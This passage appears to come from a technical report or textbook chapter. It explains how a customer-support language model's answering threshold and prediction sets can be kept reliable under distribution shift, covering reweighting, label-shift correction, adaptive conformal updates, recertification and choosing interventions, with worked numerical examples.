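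This changed little because the threshold from the practice shifts was often no stricter than the one from the ordinary tasks. At a 5% target it was never stricter, so routing could not affect any decision. At a 10% target, routing did not change the number of violations for either model. The practice shifts may have been too easy, since the smaller model got 94% of the science exam questions right.

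Routing also misses changes outside the question text. In the sets with altered options, the distance stayed the same, so no question went to the stricter threshold. When *SHIFT-JEV* removed the correct option, every remaining option was wrong, but the system abstained on only about 40% of the questions. For the larger model, the abstention rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

An earlier version included distance directly in the score. From the two practice shifts, the logistic regression learned that the language model tends to answer unfamiliar questions incorrectly. This was true of the bank requests, but the assistant requests were unfamiliar and fairly easy. The general-knowledge questions resembled the ordinary ones, but the model often got them wrong with high confidence. Across the 5%, 10% and 20% targets, including distance raised the number of violations from 16 to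 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Distance alone predicted errors little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

Group thresholds worked better for Salem and colleagues, who had labels from every group that appeared in the test.

### Reweighting old questions

If the company has labels for every group and only the mix has changed, it can recalculate one threshold for the new mix. The standard approach weights each old question by how much more common such questions have become. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, estimate the new mix from unlabelled questions. A classifier predicts the group of each new question, and the threshold for prediction sets is the smallest q for which

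Σₖ λₖ × mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Here λₖ is the estimated share of group k, nₖ is its number of calibration questions, and mₖ(q) is how many of those have a right answer with a nonconformity score of q or less.

Suppose the company has 99 calibration questions from households and 99 from businesses. At q = 0.5, the set would include the right answer for 95 of the household questions and 80 of the business ones. If businesses send 10% of the traffic, the sum is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935, which is enough for a 90% target. If they send half, the sum falls to 0.875, so the company has to raise q, which makes the sets larger.

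The shares can come from the classifier's output for one question or from its average output over a batch. The batch version needs the average shares to be right, but not every prediction. If the company does not know the groups, it can use only the old questions most similar to the new one and give the closest ones the most weight. All these versions assume that each group behaves as it did before, which would be false if there were a new product or a fact had changed.

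Wang and colleagues tested the similarity version on Llama 3 8B with a mixture of trivia and school mathematics. They set a threshold to flag a target share of the model's wrong answers, then varied the mixture 100 times. Weighted and unweighted thresholds both flagged close to the target share on average, but the share varied much less between mixtures with the weighted threshold. Trivia and mathematics are very easy to tell apart, so this is a favourable case for the method.

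Selective risk can also change when the threshold catches a fixed share of errors. If it catches 80%, a model that makes 180 errors per 1,000 questions still gives 36 wrong answers, and one that makes 300 gives 60.

Reweighting avoids collecting new labels but makes the old ones less informative. Suppose the calibration set has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the new mix is half easy and half hard. Each hard question then gets nine times the weight of an easy one. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted labels are worth about 360 equally weighted ones. A company that certifies a threshold on weighted data needs to account for the smaller effective sample.

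### Correcting for a new mix of answers

Label shift needs a different correction because the groups are the answers themselves, which the company does not know for new questions. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a method that corrects the model's probabilities and leaves the rule for setting the threshold alone. It works as follows:

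1. Start with the old share of each answer as the estimate of its new share.
2. For every recent question, multiply the model's probability for each answer by its estimated new share divided by its old share. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over the recent questions to get a better estimate of the new shares.
4. Repeat the correction and the averaging until the shares stop changing.

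Suppose 90% of "my internet is down" messages used to be caused by a loose cable and 10% by an outage. Outages then rise from 1% to a third of all messages. The correction multiplies the probability of an outage by 33.3 and that of a loose cable by 0.67. After rescaling, the probability of an outage is 85%, so the assistant changes its answer, whereas raising the threshold could only have withheld the old one.

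When a model has no training data for the task, the old shares are unknown. Iqbal and colleagues estimated them by averaging the model's predictions on earlier, unlabelled questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options, on five datasets with simulated changes in the mix. The correction lowered its ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, where Jev was initially worst calibrated. The effect on the other three datasets was not significant. Recalibrating on labelled data from before the shift lowered the error much further.

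Another comparison measured how much selective risk rose under 50 new mixes when each model kept the threshold at which it answered about 80% of the original questions. Financial sentiment was the only dataset where the rise was significantly larger for Jev than for a fine-tuned classifier, by 2.5 points. Averaged over 2,000 mixes, the difference between the two models was at most one point on every dataset.

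The correction assumes that customers with a given problem still describe it the same way. Unlabelled questions cannot confirm this, because the same messages can be consistent with different error rates, as in the earlier example of outages and loose cables.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

With a steady supply of feedback, the company does not need to know what kind of shift has occurred. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust prediction sets after each question with the update

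αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level used to build the current set, and γ is the step size. The error errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. A miss lowers the level and makes the next set larger, while a hit allows a slightly smaller set. If the level falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer.

With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, a run might go like this:

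| Question | Level | Right answer in the set? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Yes | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | No | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | No | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | Yes | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | No | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | Yes, as the set includes everything | −0.020 |

Adding up the updates over T questions gives

average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T

The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of questions, even if they are not exchangeable. In the example, the average error after 1,000 questions is within 1.9 percentage points of the target. With a step size of 0.005, the levels would be steadier, but the guaranteed margin would be 18 points.

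Meeting a long-run average error target does not guarantee that error rate in a particular week or for a particular group of customers. A system could meet a 10% target by including every possible answer for nine questions in ten and no answer for the tenth.

A system that applies the same idea to an answering threshold also has to decide how to count abstentions. Suppose it raises the threshold after a wrong answer and lowers it slightly after a right answer or an abstention. This limits the long-run rate of wrong answers per question received, not per question answered. A limit of 3.5% allows a selective risk of 5% at 70% coverage but 10% at 35% coverage. If the system instead updates only after answered questions, the limit applies to selective risk. But the threshold can then rise above every score, and the system stops answering and gets no feedback that would lower it.

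Late feedback can make the threshold overshoot. Take the earlier silent failure, in which wrong answers rose from 35 to 126 per 1,000 questions received. The company gets 1,000 questions a day, checks each answer a day later, and uses a target of 3.5% and a step size of 0.005. Nothing happens on the first day. On the second, the feedback all concerns answers given under the old threshold, and it raises the threshold by about

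1,000 × 0.005 × (0.126 − 0.035) = 0.46

A threshold that starts the day at 0.75 would end it at about 1.2, above any possible score, although a much smaller rise might have been enough. A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but also slows the response.

Incomplete feedback is hard to notice. If customers report only half of the wrong answers and the system counts unreported answers as correct, the updates will keep the reported error rate at the target while the true rate is twice as high. Checking a random sample of answers avoids this bias, but each label then represents many unchecked answers.

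### Certifying a new threshold and updating the model

Once traffic has settled, the company can collect fresh labels and certify a threshold again. It can reuse old labels after changing an instruction template, but it needs new labels for new kinds of question. Some of these come from normal work. When the assistant withholds a draft and a staff member replies instead, the company can label the draft by comparing it with the reply. The company needs these comparisons before it lowers the threshold, because answers above the current threshold provide no evidence about those below it.

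*SHIFT-JEV* certified new thresholds on 160 labelled questions per environment, after further training on each environment where an update passed its tests. On the assistant requests, with the learned uncertainty score and a 10% target, neither model answered any questions under the old threshold. Under the new one, the smaller model answered 43.2% of questions with a 4.0% risk, and the larger model answered 68.0% with a 3.4% risk.

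Results elsewhere were poor. Both models still declined every bank request. The smaller model answered only five financial tweets and got two wrong, while the larger one answered only 14 and got five wrong. On ordinary questions, the smaller model's risk was 11.3%, which was also above the target. These results come from one training run per model, but they suggest that 160 labels are too few to rely on.

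Fresh labels can do more good when used to improve the model. Xin and colleagues, who monitored the toxic-comment classifier described earlier, responded to an alarm by training it on selected recent comments. They favoured toxic comments it was likely to miss, but also included uncertain cases and harmless comments it was likely to flag. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Such an update also changes the model's scores, so the company has to set the threshold again.

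An update can also fail to help. *SHIFT-JEV* therefore accepts an update only if it significantly improves accuracy on 80 held-out questions and lowers accuracy on older questions by at most five points. This rule correctly rejected every update on unchanged data. It also rejected updates that improved the larger model's accuracy on financial tweets by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 questions were too few to confirm the gains.

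### Choosing an intervention under a budget

Lamaakal and colleagues' system chooses between such responses automatically. It uses its drift signals to estimate the probability of each of four possibilities: nothing has changed, the inputs have changed, the right answers have changed, or only a subgroup has changed. It then compares the expected gains and drawbacks of each action. It estimates the gains from simulated shifts, and a gain of 1 means that the error rate falls by ten percentage points.

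| Action | Cost | Gain if inputs changed | Gain if right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Request k labels | 0.05 per label | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Abstain and hand over | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Return to an earlier model | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Retrain | 12 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Suppose each unit of cost offsets 0.1 units of gain. If the system assigns 80% probability to a change in the inputs and 20% to a change in the answers, adapting the model has a net value of 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52, compared with 0.19 for requesting 32 labels. If the probabilities are reversed, requesting labels is worth 0.49 and adapting the model 0.28. A limit of 3,000 labels and minimum waiting times for retraining and for returning to an earlier model keep the system from repeating high-cost actions.

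Before choosing an action that uses few resources, the system checks a random sample of labels and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, it abstains and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. The table shows results on tissue images from different hospitals and on Amazon reviews over time. A violation here is a step with an error rate above 20%.

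| Policy | Cost, images / reviews | Violations, images / reviews | Steps to recover, images / reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms but take no action | 3.2 / 3.0 | 46 / 41 | 210 / 180 |
| Fixed confidence threshold of 0.6 | 9.8 / not tested | 14 / not tested | 160 / not tested |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 / 38.0 | 9 / 9 | 96 / 96 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 / 56.0 | 3 / 4 | 74 / 70 |
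| Choose actions without the upper bound | 18.7 / 17.9 | 7 / 6 | 98 / 88 |
| Full system | 24.6 / 23.5 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 60 |

On these figures, acting on alarms was safer than every fixed policy and had a lower total cost than scheduled retraining. But the published formula does not fit the results. The system requests at most 64 labels at a time, and with 64 labels the formula adds about 30 percentage points to the observed error rate. The bound would stay above 20% even if the sample had no errors, so the system should have abstained at every step. Each abstention costs 0.3, so the total cost would have passed the reported 24.6 after 82 steps. Even with no errors, getting the bound down to 20% would take about 180 labels at the first step and 370 by the thousandth. The experiments may have combined labels from several requests or used a tighter bound, but the system as described could not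 have produced these numbers.

The system also cannot change the answering threshold, which Lamaakal and colleagues leave to future work. The experiments support matching the response to the type of shift, but they do not show how changing the threshold would compare with the other actions.

### Three decisions for the support assistant

Raising the threshold removes the answers with scores between the old threshold and the new one. This lowers selective risk only if those answers are wrong more often than the answers given under the old threshold as a whole. The table shows this comparison for three invented shifts at a company that may raise its threshold from 0.75 to 0.90. Each row starts with 1,000 questions.

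| What changed | Wrong / answered at 0.75 | Wrong / answered at 0.90 | Error rate of the removed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers reword their questions | 62 / 620 (10.0%) | 17 / 420 (4.0%) | 22.5% |
| Customers ask about a new router with a familiar name | 115 / 700 (16.4%) | 93 / 520 (17.9%) | 12.2% |
| The refund window changes | 95 / 700 (13.6%) | 73 / 500 (14.6%) | 11.0% |

**Reworded questions.** The assistant's confidence scores are lower on wordings it handles badly, so most new errors score below 0.90. The stricter threshold brings the risk under the 5% target, but it also sends 200 more questions to staff, including 155 that the assistant would have answered correctly. The company can use the stricter threshold straight away, then label some reworded questions to check whether a looser one is safe.

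**A new router.** The assistant confuses the new router with an older one and answers with high confidence. Tightening the threshold mainly removes right answers about other subjects, so the error rate among the remaining answers rises. If 120 of the 700 answers concern the new router and 85 of those are wrong, sending staff every question that names it leaves 30 errors in 580 answers, or 5.2%. A stricter threshold could catch errors about an obscure old router with an unfamiliar name, because the assistant's confidence scores would probably fall.

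The refund window has changed since last week, so the assistant's 60 answers about it are now wrong, though all have scores of at least 0.95. Even a threshold of 0.95 would leave 68 errors in 400 answers, or 17%. Withdrawing the refund answers leaves 35 errors in 640, or 5.5%, and supplying the new policy restores the original 5% error rate at full coverage. A threshold that adjusts itself from feedback would do badly here because it would withhold nearly all the other answers before it rose high enough to stop the refund answers.
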